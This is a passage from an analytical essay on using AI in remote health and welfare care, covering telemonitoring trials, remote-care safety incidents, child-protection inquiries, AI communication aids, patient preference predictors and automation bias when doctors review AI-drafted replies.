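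Later trials have not settled the question either. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a systematic review of 32 trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and mostly neutral effects on readmissions. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* lists several trials that found no benefit, including some in which nurses provided care by telephone. An agency that buys an AI calling service because of TIM-HF2 would be relying on one of the best of these mixed results, which came from a service with far more clinical staff than a welfare office has.

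Patients who use monitoring regularly do better, but the monitoring may not be the reason. *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death* (Haynes, Tancredi and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of 538 patients from another trial, BEAT-HF, found that when patients weighed themselves more regularly in a given week, their risk of hospitalisation or death afterwards was lower. Some may have stopped weighing themselves because they already felt ill, in which case a missing reading would be a warning sign.

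### Sorting the queue or cutting it

In TIM-HF2, staff reviewed every patient's data, and rules decided only the order. Hinrichs and colleagues used the trial's records to ask whether AI could let staff review fewer patients. They trained a model to predict a heart failure hospitalisation within seven days, then simulated a year of monitoring for 195 patients whose data was not used in training. If staff had reviewed only the 10% of patients with the highest scores each day, they would have reviewed at least once 81% of those who were about to go into hospital, compared with about 71% under the old rules. Reviewing the top third by the model's score would have raised the 81% to 95%.

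These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers counted a case as detected if the patient came up for review on any of the seven days before admission. A rota that covered one-seventh of the patients each day, without AI, would score 100%. The model's advantage is that it should direct attention to patients while they are getting worse, when a nurse has something to notice. The simulation couldn't test whether the nurse would notice it, and Hinrichs and colleagues say a study with live patients is still necessary.

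The 10% policy would also leave 19% of the patients who went into hospital without any review in the week before admission. If AI sorts the queue, a patient with a misleadingly low score waits longer for a review, but if it cuts the queue, she may not get one at all. Hinrichs and colleagues recommend limiting how many days any patient can go without a review. A service could combine this limit with the 10% policy by reviewing the top 10% and a rotating seventh of all patients each day. Staff would review at most a quarter of patients on any day, and no patient would go more than a week without a review.

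With the rota, staff would also notice patients who have stopped sending data, if they know to look for gaps. Hinrichs and colleagues filled in a missing daily value with the patient's previous one where they could. Few values were missing, so this is unlikely to have affected their results much. In everyday use, however, the same method could keep repeating the last weight of a patient who has stopped using the scale, making their weight look stable.

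## Signs that are not put into words

A bathroom scale can show that a patient has gained two kilos, and a check-in call can record that she feels tired, but neither would show a nurse that her lips are blue, that she holds on to the furniture when she walks, or that her son answers every question before she can. Clients seldom describe such signs, because they haven't noticed them, don't know that they matter or would rather hide them. The woman in the armchair did mention that her shoes wouldn't go on, but a visitor could have seen her feet even if she hadn't.

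### From the room to the transcript

A professional on the telephone cannot see, smell or touch what they could in person, but they can still hear some signs that a transcript leaves out. In a transcript, "I'm fine" looks the same whether the client said it at once or after four seconds of silence.

| Sign | In the room | On the phone | In a plain transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour, weight, hygiene, way of walking | Yes | No | Only if someone mentions it |
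| Smell, such as ketones on the breath in untreated diabetes | Yes | No | Only if someone mentions it |
| A cold or filthy home | On a home visit | Rarely | Only if someone mentions it |
| Breathlessness | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Hesitation, a flat or frightened voice | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Another person listening | Usually | Only if they make a noise | Only if the software marks a second voice |

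Video often shows only the head and shoulders, so it restores fewer unspoken signs than one might expect. Photographs can mislead too. In one British case, parents who were worried about their baby's colour during feeds sent in pictures. The clinician could not easily see the blue tinge of low oxygen on the baby's dark skin, and the baby turned out to have a serious heart defect.

### Ninety-five incidents in general practice

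That case comes from *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023), which examined 95 safety incidents in the UK. These were 69 complaints to NHS England, 16 closed negligence claims, six cases from the Welsh urgent-care line and four from an investigation into telephone advice about COVID-19. The researchers also followed 12 general practices from 2021 to 2023 to learn how staff prevented such incidents. Almost all the incidents involved telephone calls, and the clinicians and call handlers were human. The study therefore shows what people miss at a distance, but it can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would miss the same things.

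Some of the errors began when a problem that needed an examination was handled by phone. An elderly woman rang her GP after an out-of-hours service had diagnosed constipation over the phone. The GP prescribed laxatives without seeing her. The next day she went to hospital with a bowel obstruction caused by a trapped hernia, and she died in the operating theatre. A man with diabetes and kidney disease had no in-person appointment for a year, and died after a leg amputation. Diabetes reviews should include checking the patient's feet, which can't be done by phone.

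In other cases, the clinician or call handler asked too few questions or the wrong ones. A woman 28 weeks pregnant whose waters had broken thought she was leaking urine, and the call handler followed the script for urinary problems. The clinician who took over accepted the same history, and the baby missed the early steroid treatment given before a premature birth. A 73-year-old woman with diabetes complained of throat pain. The surgery diagnosed a virus, and she died at home of a heart attack.

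Payne and colleagues also found poor rapport and too little attention to patients' social circumstances. The results included missed and late diagnoses, delayed referrals, wrong treatment and poor advice about what to do if symptoms got worse. The patients who seemed most at risk had:

- complex existing conditions;
- heart or abdominal emergencies;
- vague or general symptoms;
- symptoms that had not responded to treatment;
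- safeguarding problems, meaning a risk of abuse or neglect;
- difficulty communicating, for example because of language, deafness or cognitive impairment.

Many of the people whom welfare offices ring would fit at least one of these descriptions.

Such incidents are extremely rare. The researchers searched several years of records from national bodies and found fewer than 100, and the practices they were following at first reported worries but no actual harm. They also could not be sure that the telephone caused the harm in any given case. An argument for banning remote care has to account for both the rarity of these incidents and the uncertainty about their cause.

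The finding is less reassuring when a client has only one channel. Most of the 95 cases came to light because someone complained or made a claim, and in at least two that person was the patient's son or daughter. A client with no such relative would be less likely to appear in the records. These patients could also go to an emergency department or, in most practices, eventually get an in-person appointment. Several did, which is how doctors found out what the telephone calls had missed.

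### Staff who didn't follow the script

Staff often acted on a hunch, so the practices avoided more incidents than their procedures alone would explain. One GP took a call from a father who did not sound very worried about his child. The GP switched to video anyway and saw the skin sucking in between the child's ribs, a sign of serious trouble breathing. A trainee GP spoke to a man who wanted only painkillers for his sinuses. The story didn't quite make sense and the man "sounded unwell", so the trainee insisted on seeing him. He was lying down in the waiting room when the trainee came to fetch him, and only then mentioned his shoulder pain. The hospital diagnosed a heart attack.

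A nurse in another practice sometimes made unannounced home visits to two older patients who had no telephone. In a fourth practice, a receptionist noticed that a routine request for a sick note mentioned feeling suicidal, and moved the request to the urgent list. Doctors there had told her to mark doubtful cases as urgent and leave the decision to them.

Receptionists who took the initiative did not always succeed. A young Afghan man with little English walked into a surgery on a busy day and asked to be seen. He argued with one receptionist and accused her of racism. A second receptionist talked to him, looked at his record and concluded that he had an infection that needed prompt treatment. She pressed the duty doctor to see him that day, but the doctor refused because of the argument.

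An AI system could match some of this. It would read every sick-note request to the end, and a current model would be unlikely to overlook a mention of suicide. It would not take offence at an angry patient. In one of the fatal cases, a receptionist promised a breathless woman an emergency call-back, got distracted by someone in the waiting room and never put her on the list. Software seldom fails in that way, and it doesn't have to hurry because 30 other people are waiting, although an agency can impose a time limit, as NAVER did with CareCall.

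The causes that don't depend on a human being tired or busy would also apply to an AI. It can't smell ketones or feel an abdomen. It may choose the wrong set of questions because it accepts the client's own explanation, as the call handler did with the pregnant woman. If it asks "Is this an emergency?", it will get the same poor answers. Staff at one practice asked that question of a man with lung disease who was increasingly short of breath. He said no, they booked him in for two weeks later, and he died before the appointment.

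An AI may also be unable to act on a correct suspicion. The trainee could bring the man in, and the nurse could knock on the door. Out-of-hours services have turned these judgements into rules of thumb, such as seeing a child in person if the parent rings back and never assessing abdominal pain remotely. An agency could give its software the same rules, but they would be useless unless the software could book a visit and staff were free to make it.

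### When someone else is listening

The out-of-hours services also had a rule to be cautious about histories from third parties. A doctor who rang about a feverish 16-year-old spoke to her older sister, decided that the girl probably had glandular fever and advised rest. The girl died of sepsis. According to Payne and colleagues, a key omission in that call was that the doctor never asked why the patient couldn't come to the phone.

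The sister presumably meant well, but a controlling partner, parent or carer may answer the phone to stop the client from talking, or put the call on loudspeaker and stand beside her. The client will then say that everything is fine, and the AI will record this accurately. The usual remedies for a poor summary, such as quoting the client or keeping the recording, don't help, because she did say those words and nothing audible shows that she was under pressure.

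A direct question about abuse can put a client in danger if her abuser hears it. A careful human caller first asks whether she is alone, and keeps to questions she can answer with yes or no. Software can do the same, but she may say she is alone because someone has told her to. Staff also need to consider what the system does after the call, because the abuser may check her phone and see a text message offering the number of a domestic abuse helpline.

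Some emergency and support services have devised signals for people who can't speak freely. In Britain, someone who dials 999 from a mobile phone and stays silent can press 55 to reach the police. In 2020, the Canadian Women's Foundation introduced a hand signal for video calls, in which the caller shows her palm, tucks in her thumb and closes her fingers over it. These signals work only if the client knows them and the recipient recognises them. A check-in service that treats silence as a dropped call would miss the silent caller, and an audio-only service would miss the hand signal.

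### Asking about partner violence by computer

A good counterargument is that some clients tell a machine things they would keep from a person, which could matter a great deal for partner violence. In *Approaches to Screening for Intimate Partner Violence in Health Care Settings*, MacMillan, Wathen and colleagues (2006) assigned 2,461 women in Ontario emergency departments, family practices and women's clinics to be asked about such violence in a face-to-face interview, a written questionnaire or a computer questionnaire. Overall, the method made no significant difference to the share who reported abuse in the past year. The women liked the face-to-face interview least.

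So a nurse who asks the question aloud has no clear advantage over a screen, at least in getting women to answer yes. But the trial included only women whom clinic staff could see apart from anyone who came with them, and a telephone call to a woman's home can't guarantee that privacy.

The difference could be large. Suppose that 40 of the agency's 1,000 clients are being abused by a partner or carer, and that half of them take the automated call within the abuser's hearing. If 80% disclose the abuse when they are alone but only 10% do when someone can overhear, 18 of the 40 will disclose it on the call. That is 45%, compared with the 80% that a test in a private room would have found.

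Nobody can yet replace these numbers with real ones from the general practice incidents. Payne and colleagues tried and failed to obtain safeguarding cases, which they expect social care audits would contain. The Ontario result is therefore least useful for the kind of remote screening that would be most like an AI welfare call. An agency could get some evidence by asking the same clients again in private at their next clinic visit and comparing the answers.

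### Victoria Climbié

Abuse and neglect can also continue when professionals are present. Victoria Climbié, aged eight, died in London on 25 February 2000 with 128 injuries. Her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, had brought her to Europe with the promise of a better life. A court later convicted Kouao and Carl Manning, whose flat they lived in, of murder.

Victoria's social worker at Haringey council had the case for 211 days. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) found that she saw Victoria four times, never for more than 30 minutes, and that their conversations hardly went beyond "hello, how are you?" Weekly automated calls would have made about 30 contacts in that time and probably included more questions, but Kouao would have answered the phone.

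Kouao was already the intermediary, and in practice almost the only channel. The social worker said Kouao and Manning had "totally set up" her two home visits, at which she saw a contented girl playing with a doll. The second visit dealt mainly with Kouao's need for better housing. The social worker did not find out on either visit how Victoria spent her days. She told the inquiry that she was not a detective and worked with the facts as people presented them to her. Laming agreed that she was not a detective, but did not accept that she should work with the facts as presented. He argued that social workers owe families "respectful uncertainty", which means treating them courteously while weighing what they say.

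Some professionals had doubts, and by November 1999 they had noted at a meeting about the case the need for "some proof that the child is hers". The inquiry could not establish what prompted this, but it lists signs that might have, including the lack of warmth between Kouao and Victoria, the difference in how they dressed, and Kouao's rare visits when Victoria was in hospital. A transcript would have left out nearly all of these. Nobody asked for the proof, and the police later found that Kouao's passport had a photograph of a different girl.

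Software might have done better with the paperwork. According to the dates in Haringey's file, Kouao had her first child at nine or ten, and her country of birth changed from one document to another. A program like the one Pugh and colleagues built to compare patients' statements with their records could have flagged both within seconds, but someone would still have had to go and ask Kouao about them.

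In December and January, the social worker tried to visit Manning's flat three times and got no reply. Laming thinks Victoria may have been a few yards from the door, lying in the bath where Kouao and Manning kept her tied up. The social worker concluded that the family had gone to France, and Haringey closed the case on the day Victoria died.

An office that relies on automated calls faces the same decision whenever a client stops answering. "No contact" can mean that she has moved, is tired of the calls or can't get to the phone. Community Care highlights the inquiry's recommendation that no council should close a vulnerable child's case until someone has seen and spoken to both the child and the carer. A similar rule for adults would stop an office from closing a case because of unanswered calls alone.

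### Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson

Seeing the child is not enough either. The *National review into the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson* (2022) examined the deaths of two children in England in 2020 and whether they reflected wider problems in child protection. Arthur, who was six, moved with his father into his stepmother's home at the start of the first lockdown. Social workers visited him there, but he died within three months of the move.

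Harry Ferguson, who studies social work at the University of Birmingham, asks how professionals could be present with a child like Arthur and miss the abuse. From watching such visits, he argues that angry and controlling parents make social workers afraid and anxious, which affects whether they notice the child in front of them. Fear of infection probably made this worse in Arthur's case. An AI has no such fear, which is an advantage over a frightened visitor. But an angry parent can hang up on an automated caller without having to hide the child.

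Star was 16 months old and could not have told a social worker or a machine what was happening to her, however private the conversation. In both cases, relatives who had seen the children themselves had raised concerns with the authorities. Their reports were a second source of information that a call to the child's carer can't replace.

Reviews like this one make the signs look more obvious than they were. In Professional Social Work's *Focus on practice 'failures' rather than context in review into Arthur Labinjo-Hughes* (2022), a social work professor objects that the reviewers could spend months on one child with all the information in front of them, while practitioners were very busy. He also thinks the review paid too little attention to practitioners' working conditions. His objection is a fair warning against assuming that one more visit would have saved either child. Working conditions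 also matter to any plan to use AI to reduce visits, since a social worker who makes fewer visits might notice more if each one is longer, but would probably notice less if they also take on more cases.

### Software that analyses the voice

Software can search a recording for signs that a transcript leaves out and a busy listener would miss. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that analyses how people sound, not what they say, and needs about 25 seconds of free speech. The researchers used recordings from 14,898 adults, mostly to train the tool, and compared its results with participants' scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%.

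This is much better than chance, and a social worker with 40 summaries to read can't hear anyone's voice. But the tool would be hard to use as an alarm. If 200 of the agency's 1,000 clients were depressed, it would flag about 143 of them, miss 57, and also flag 212 people who were not depressed. At 15 minutes each, the 355 alerts would take staff almost 89 hours. The results might work better as one of several reasons to move a client up the queue.

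The comparison with a questionnaire also limits what the study can show. A participant who was depressed but denied it on the form would count as healthy, so if the tool detected depression in her voice, the researchers would have recorded a false alarm. It is therefore still unclear whether the tool can detect depression that people conceal, which is the main reason to want one for a client who says she is fine. Some of the researchers also worked for Kintsugi, the company that developed the tool.

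Welfare calls would give the software less speech to analyse, because they are short and many clients say very little. Some might never produce 25 seconds of speech. Age, a stroke, a cold or a poor line can also change how a voice sounds, so an agency would have to test the tool on its own clients before relying on it.

Detecting a second person in the room may be a more practical use. Software can often tell two voices apart, and it could alert staff when someone prompts the client or answers for her. It would also flag many relatives who are only helping, and it would miss an abuser who listens in silence.

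## Answering in the client's place

A professional may at least notice when a relative answers for a client, as a son did while interpreting in Basel. But if an AI system answers for her, the words appear on her screen or come from her device, and the professional can't tell how many of them she chose.

The AI can contribute anything from the end of a word to a decision about her treatment:

| What the AI does | What the client contributes | Can she reject the result? |
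|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | The start of the sentence | Yes, by typing on |
| Expands a few letters or words into a sentence | The letters or words, and a choice of sentence | Yes, if she reads the options and can spell out her own |
| Rewrites a message | A full draft | Yes, if she notices what changed |
| Answers from stored data | Things she said in the past | Only if she sees the answer before it goes out |
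| Predicts her wishes once she can no longer decide | Past statements and records | No, someone else has to do it for her |

A long sentence may contain very little from the client. If she types nothing and picks one of five suggested sentences, her choice conveys at most 2.3 bits of information. If she can only accept or refuse a single suggestion, her answer conveys at most one bit. The sentence may be exactly what she wanted to say, but a nurse shouldn't treat every detail in it as something the client reported.

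### AI in communication aids

People who can't rely on speech often use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), such as typing words for a device to say. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while some AAC users manage about two. At that speed, "I get puffed lying flat" takes two and a half minutes, about twice as long as an average CareCall conversation.

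*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a system that lets people who type with their eyes enter only the first letter of each word. In one example, "ishpitb" becomes "I saw him play in the bedroom". The system offers five sentences. If none is right, the user can correct a word or, at worst, spell out the whole sentence. Two users with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, entered text 29% to 60% faster than with conventional word suggestions.

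The model also uses the other person's side of the conversation. In simulations, it found about two-thirds of the sentences from initials alone when it had the earlier turns, and about half as many without them. But this also lets the question influence the answer. If a nurse asks whether the pain has eased, "iib" could mean "it is better" or "it is bad", and her wording may determine which is listed first. An alert user will pick the right one, but Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept bigger predictions as they tire, and a client in pain is likely to be tired.

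In *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), the lead researcher, a full-time AAC user, trained a model on seven months of his own messages and then used it for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. He averaged 41.7 words a minute when he accepted suggestions and 31.4 when he didn't, but his speed varied so much that chance may explain part of the difference.

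He mostly felt in control, but he once accepted a suggested sentence ending that was accurate but not what he had intended to write, and he noticed the model steering him towards familiar topics and vocabulary. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The friend doubted more than the AI's share of the messages warranted. A professional with the same doubt might dismiss a complaint that the client had typed herself.

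The researcher also censored himself while the app was saving his words, and he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. A client who wants to complain about her carer may not have another app to use.

He could read, type and reject suggestions easily, so his experience is weak evidence about clients who can't. Most AAC users also have other ways to communicate. The seven people interviewed for *Why So Serious?* (2024) used expressions, gestures or their own voices as well as their devices. For one man who could not move his body on his own, the device was probably much closer to being his only channel.

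The same researchers built four interfaces for making jokes, which don't work if they come late. In two, users chose parts of the conversation or keywords and could edit the result. The third spoke the chosen joke immediately, without an editing step, and the fourth generated a joke from the conversation around it. Some AAC users will give up some control to speak in time. An answer about pain can usually wait a few seconds longer, so an aid could ask the client to confirm any statement about her health before speaking it.

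Confirmation is less reliable when the AI rewrites a whole message. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites evidence that writing aids can change a text's style and also shift its meaning towards conventional views. A client who types "Don't send that man again" might approve "I would prefer a different carer", which is more polite but gives the office less reason to ask what he did.

Stored data creates a different problem, because it can be out of date. *SocializeChat* (2025) describes an aid that suggests sentences based on a user's personal memories. The 16 older adults who tried it had speech impairments but understood language normally. Most felt the suggestions matched their thoughts, and they chose without much hesitation. This is convenient for a chat about grandchildren, but if a nurse asks how the client is sleeping, a stored memory can only supply how she slept before.

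### The warning from facilitated communication

Facilitated communication shows how wrong well-meaning people can be about who is speaking. The method began in Australia in 1977 and spread through the United States from the late 1980s. A facilitator supported the hand or arm of a person with autism or another disability, who then seemed to type. Some families read fluent sentences that appeared to come from children who had never spoken.

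To find out who was writing the typed messages, Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) used a T-shaped screen that let them show the client one picture and the facilitator another. The client then typed the name of the picture with the facilitator's help. The pairs typed the correct name only when the facilitator had seen the same picture, as Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi explain in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*.

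The trials in which the client and the facilitator saw different pictures showed who was writing. If both people see a cup and the pair types "cup", either could have written it. But if the client sees a cup, the facilitator sees a shoe and the pair types "shoe", the word came from the facilitator. In these trials, the pairs correctly named only the facilitators' pictures. The clients also failed to name the pictures when they typed alone and when the facilitator had not seen the picture.

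Supporters objected that testing might make clients lose confidence. Researchers answered much of this objection by testing 23 people in their usual settings, with facilitators of their choice and no special equipment. They showed each client a picture of a familiar object while the facilitator was away, then asked the pair to type what it was. They ran three trials on each of two days, and no client succeeded.

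Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators seem genuinely unaware of writing the messages and are surprised to learn that they did. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. In 1994, the American Psychological Association warned against using such messages to confirm or deny abuse, or to make diagnostic or treatment decisions.

A client who fails a test may still have something to say. Rom Houben, a Belgian man, had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state for 23 years when doctors used brain imaging to help conclude, in 2006, that he was conscious but unable to move. Caregivers then said he was typing with a facilitator. Researchers who evaluated him disputed this, but he could have been fully conscious even if he wrote none of the messages.

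### Testing an AI aid

An AAC user who types on her own is in a very different position, because nobody guides her hand. The warning becomes more relevant as the AI supplies more of the message. A clinic could adapt the picture test like this:

1. Turn off the aid's camera and microphone, and show the client a picture while the person who will question her is out of the room.
2. Turn the aid back on and ask her what she saw.
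3. In some trials, put a different object in the AI's stored notes.
4. Repeat the test with the AI's suggestions turned off.

The questioner must not know the answer, because the AI may use clues in the question. In a test of 20 trials with ten equally likely pictures, guessing would produce two correct answers on average, and would produce eight or more in fewer than one in 2,000 tests. Answers that match the false notes would show that stored data can override the client. The trials without suggestions show whether she can name the pictures. If she can't name them with or without the AI, staff have no good evidence that its messages are hers, and shouldn't base a serious decision on them alone.

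Naming a picture is an easy test, because the client has an obvious word to look for. Tests should also include messages that the model rates as unlikely. Suppose a client is in pain on ten mornings out of 100, and the aid always offers "I'm fine" first. If she accepts this by mistake on two of the ten, the aid conveys the right message on 98 mornings but loses a fifth of her reports of pain. Frisch and colleagues suggest that researchers ask users to write text they expect to be difficult for the system. For a care service, that should include refusals, complaints and bad news.

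Unlike a facilitator, an aid can record which words the client typed and which the AI supplied. A professional who sees that the client typed "iib" and accepted "it is better" knows to ask again. But the record can't show whether the client meant to accept the phrase.

### When the client can no longer decide

A patient in a coma can't reject anything, so someone has to answer for her. In medicine, this person is called a surrogate and is usually a relative. In many countries, surrogates are supposed to follow "substituted judgment", which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides into working out what the patient would have decided and then doing it.

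Researchers can test the first step much as they tested facilitated communication, by asking patients who can still answer and hiding their answers from their surrogates. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the studies used 151 imagined scenarios, most about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

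Patients may not know in advance what they would want in a coma, and their wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Most patients want their loved ones to decide for them, according to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*. A patient might reasonably want her daughter to decide, even if her daughter would mistake her wishes and a program would guess them correctly.

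*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would estimate her wishes from surveys of people of similar age and background. Critics objected that this would treat her as a typical member of a group. Earp and colleagues therefore propose the P4, a language model trained on her own emails, health records, past treatment choices and, if possible, answers she gave to medical questions while she was well.

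### How well predictors do

Starke and Jox, two critics of the P4, helped build early models similar to it. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its three models were correct up to 70.6% of the time, and all three, including one that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' partners.

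That result reflects poorly on partners, but accuracy alone can mislead. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time and wrong about everyone who would refuse it. Doctors also need to know how often relying on a predictor would lead them to withhold treatment from someone who wanted it, because that mistake may be impossible to reverse.

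Language models have had mixed results. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, predicted choices with about 70% accuracy after seeing sample answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five samples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the earlier success came from data in which people had similar preferences, so it remained unclear whether a model could predict the choices of someone who differed from the rest.

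*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this with moral choices about who should receive a transplant. Language models barely improved when given 20 of a person's earlier choices. A small conventional model trained on the same 20 reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose between the patients, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

Prompting a model with examples is different from training it on a person's writing, so this doesn't rule out the P4. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point to AI simulations of 1,052 people, based on two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much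 better than most surrogates achieve. But the simulations' 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, while a surrogate's accuracy is the share of the patient's choices they predict correctly. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68% of all the answers, which was also the surrogates' accuracy in the 2006 review, though on different questions.

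NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but not how many people took part or whether they answered before seeing the prototype's answers. If they saw those first, some of the agreement may have come from politeness or automation bias.

### Objections to the P4

Starke and Jox worry that a personalised model could adopt the patient's favourite phrases while giving the answer most common in its general training data. A family might find such an answer very persuasive. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how strongly personal data affects the model, and that only experiments can settle the matter. That is fair, but the experiments should include plenty of people with unusual wishes, because a model that ignores individual differences will still do well on people with common ones.

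Critics also doubt that social media posts reveal what a person values. Earp and colleagues answer that people also present themselves favourably when they discuss future care with a doctor, and that the P4 could use other data. To protect the patient's privacy, they want her consent in advance where possible, and say the model could run on a local computer without sending her emails anywhere. If she never consented, a surrogate might have to decide whether to hand over her private messages, and she might have minded that disclosure more than a wrong prediction.

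*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a more basic difficulty. If the patient left clear evidence about her wishes, her family can use it without a P4, and if she didn't, it is hard to see how her shopping history could replace it. The best reply is that the evidence may exist where nobody will find it. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 citing an old email in which a man said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. But then the email matters more than the prediction, and the family should be able to open it to read the remark in context and check that the AI did not invent it.

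Relatives may also feel that they have to prove the machine wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional and leave the decision with humans, but a husband who disagreed with his wife's parents could still find it hard to argue with a program that sounded like her. The P4 has more to offer a patient without relatives, because strangers who know nothing about her may otherwise make the decision. But she would also have nobody to point out that the prediction was unlike her.

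Some critics would rather spend the money on advance directives, in which people record their wishes while they can. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of work on directives have had limited success. The two approaches could be combined, with a P4 drafting a directive for the person to correct while she is still well. NUS Medicine's version similarly asks people about scenarios and shows which values led to each suggestion. This seems the most promising use of the idea because the client can still reject what the system suggests.

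### Patients who bring their own AI

Many patients who can speak for themselves now use an AI to prepare what they tell the doctor. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients who kept diaries of their language model use for four weeks. The patients used the models to understand medical terms, communicate with clinicians and negotiate decisions.

Campos (2025), in *Generative AI as Third Agent*, describes how chatbots helped his elderly father, who had a severe itchy rash and faced a months-long wait to see a dermatologist. Campos gave several chatbots his father's records, blood results and photographs. They suggested a link with his father's kidney disease, and Campos put together a treatment plan, which he checked through online searches and emails to medical professionals. He also had the plan translated into Portuguese so that his father could take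 part in the decision. The rash improved significantly within ten days.

It might have improved anyway, and few patients have a son who can compare several models and question their advice. Campos acknowledges that AI may widen the gap between people who can use it well and those who can't, and that patients, like doctors, may be prone to automation bias.

If the woman who sleeps in her armchair asked an AI about her tight shoes, a good model would ask whether she got breathless lying flat, and tell her to ring the doctor that day. It could also help her explain why she was ringing, which might matter to someone who doesn't like to bother him. But if she mentioned only the shoes and the armchair, the AI might suggest that her feet were swelling because she sat too much. She could then tell the doctor, "My feet swell because I'm always in my chair", and he would hear a plausible explanation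 in her own voice.

A written message is riskier, because the doctor can't hear how the patient talks about her symptoms. A woman in the early stages of dementia might send a clear, well-organised account that hides her confusion. If the surgery uses its own AI to summarise or sort messages, the doctor may read one model's summary of another model's text. The two may agree because the models share tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence that either describes her accurately. A surgery could ask patients to include what they typed before the AI edited it. During an appointment, the doctor can put the prepared account aside and ask what the patient noticed first.

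## Answering in the professional's or the family's place

The AI system that carries a reply back to the client may also have written some or all of it. Often it writes a draft for the professional to review. When a patient messages her doctor through an online portal, a language model reads the message and part of her record and suggests an answer, which the doctor can send, edit or replace with her own. On a CareCall call, the client hears each sentence moments after the software generates it, so nobody can review it first. Staff may read it the next day or not at all.

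Patients can rarely tell how much of a reply came from the person who signed it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which five patient advisers could not tell AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages.

### Doctors who check the drafts

In a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

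Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. At least a fifth of the doctors must therefore have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counts every edited draft as checked would overestimate how much checking its doctors do.

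Automation bias probably explains much of this. Most of the drafts were sound, and each sound draft gives the reader slightly more reason to trust the next. The draft also changes the doctor's task. Instead of starting from a blank page and asking what might be wrong with the child, she only has to decide whether a stomach bug sounds reasonable, and for many sick children it does. Five of the 20 doctors noticed the problem. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

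Tiredness could have caused some of the misses, and a few doctors might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without a draft. To measure the bias, researchers would have to give some doctors the same messages with no draft and compare the results.

Better drafts make patients safer but also make checking less useful. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty. If doctors miss 65% of such errors, about 14% of replies go out wrong. If a better model gets only 1% of drafts wrong, and doctors who have come to rely on it miss 90% of those errors, 0.9% of replies go out wrong. But the doctors then catch only one error in every 1,000 drafts, so the hospital is relying almost entirely on the model.

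In an older experiment, reported in 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, had GPT-4 draft answers to 100 invented questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists judged that 58.3% of the drafts could be sent unedited. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, and 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death, most often because the draft did not say to seek care urgently.

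Those rates come from an old model, but another result may hold up better. The replies oncologists produced by editing GPT-4's drafts were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies the same doctors wrote unaided. Some of the text they kept was useful explanation that a busy doctor would have left out. But the drafts still influenced what patients would read, even after a doctor revised them.

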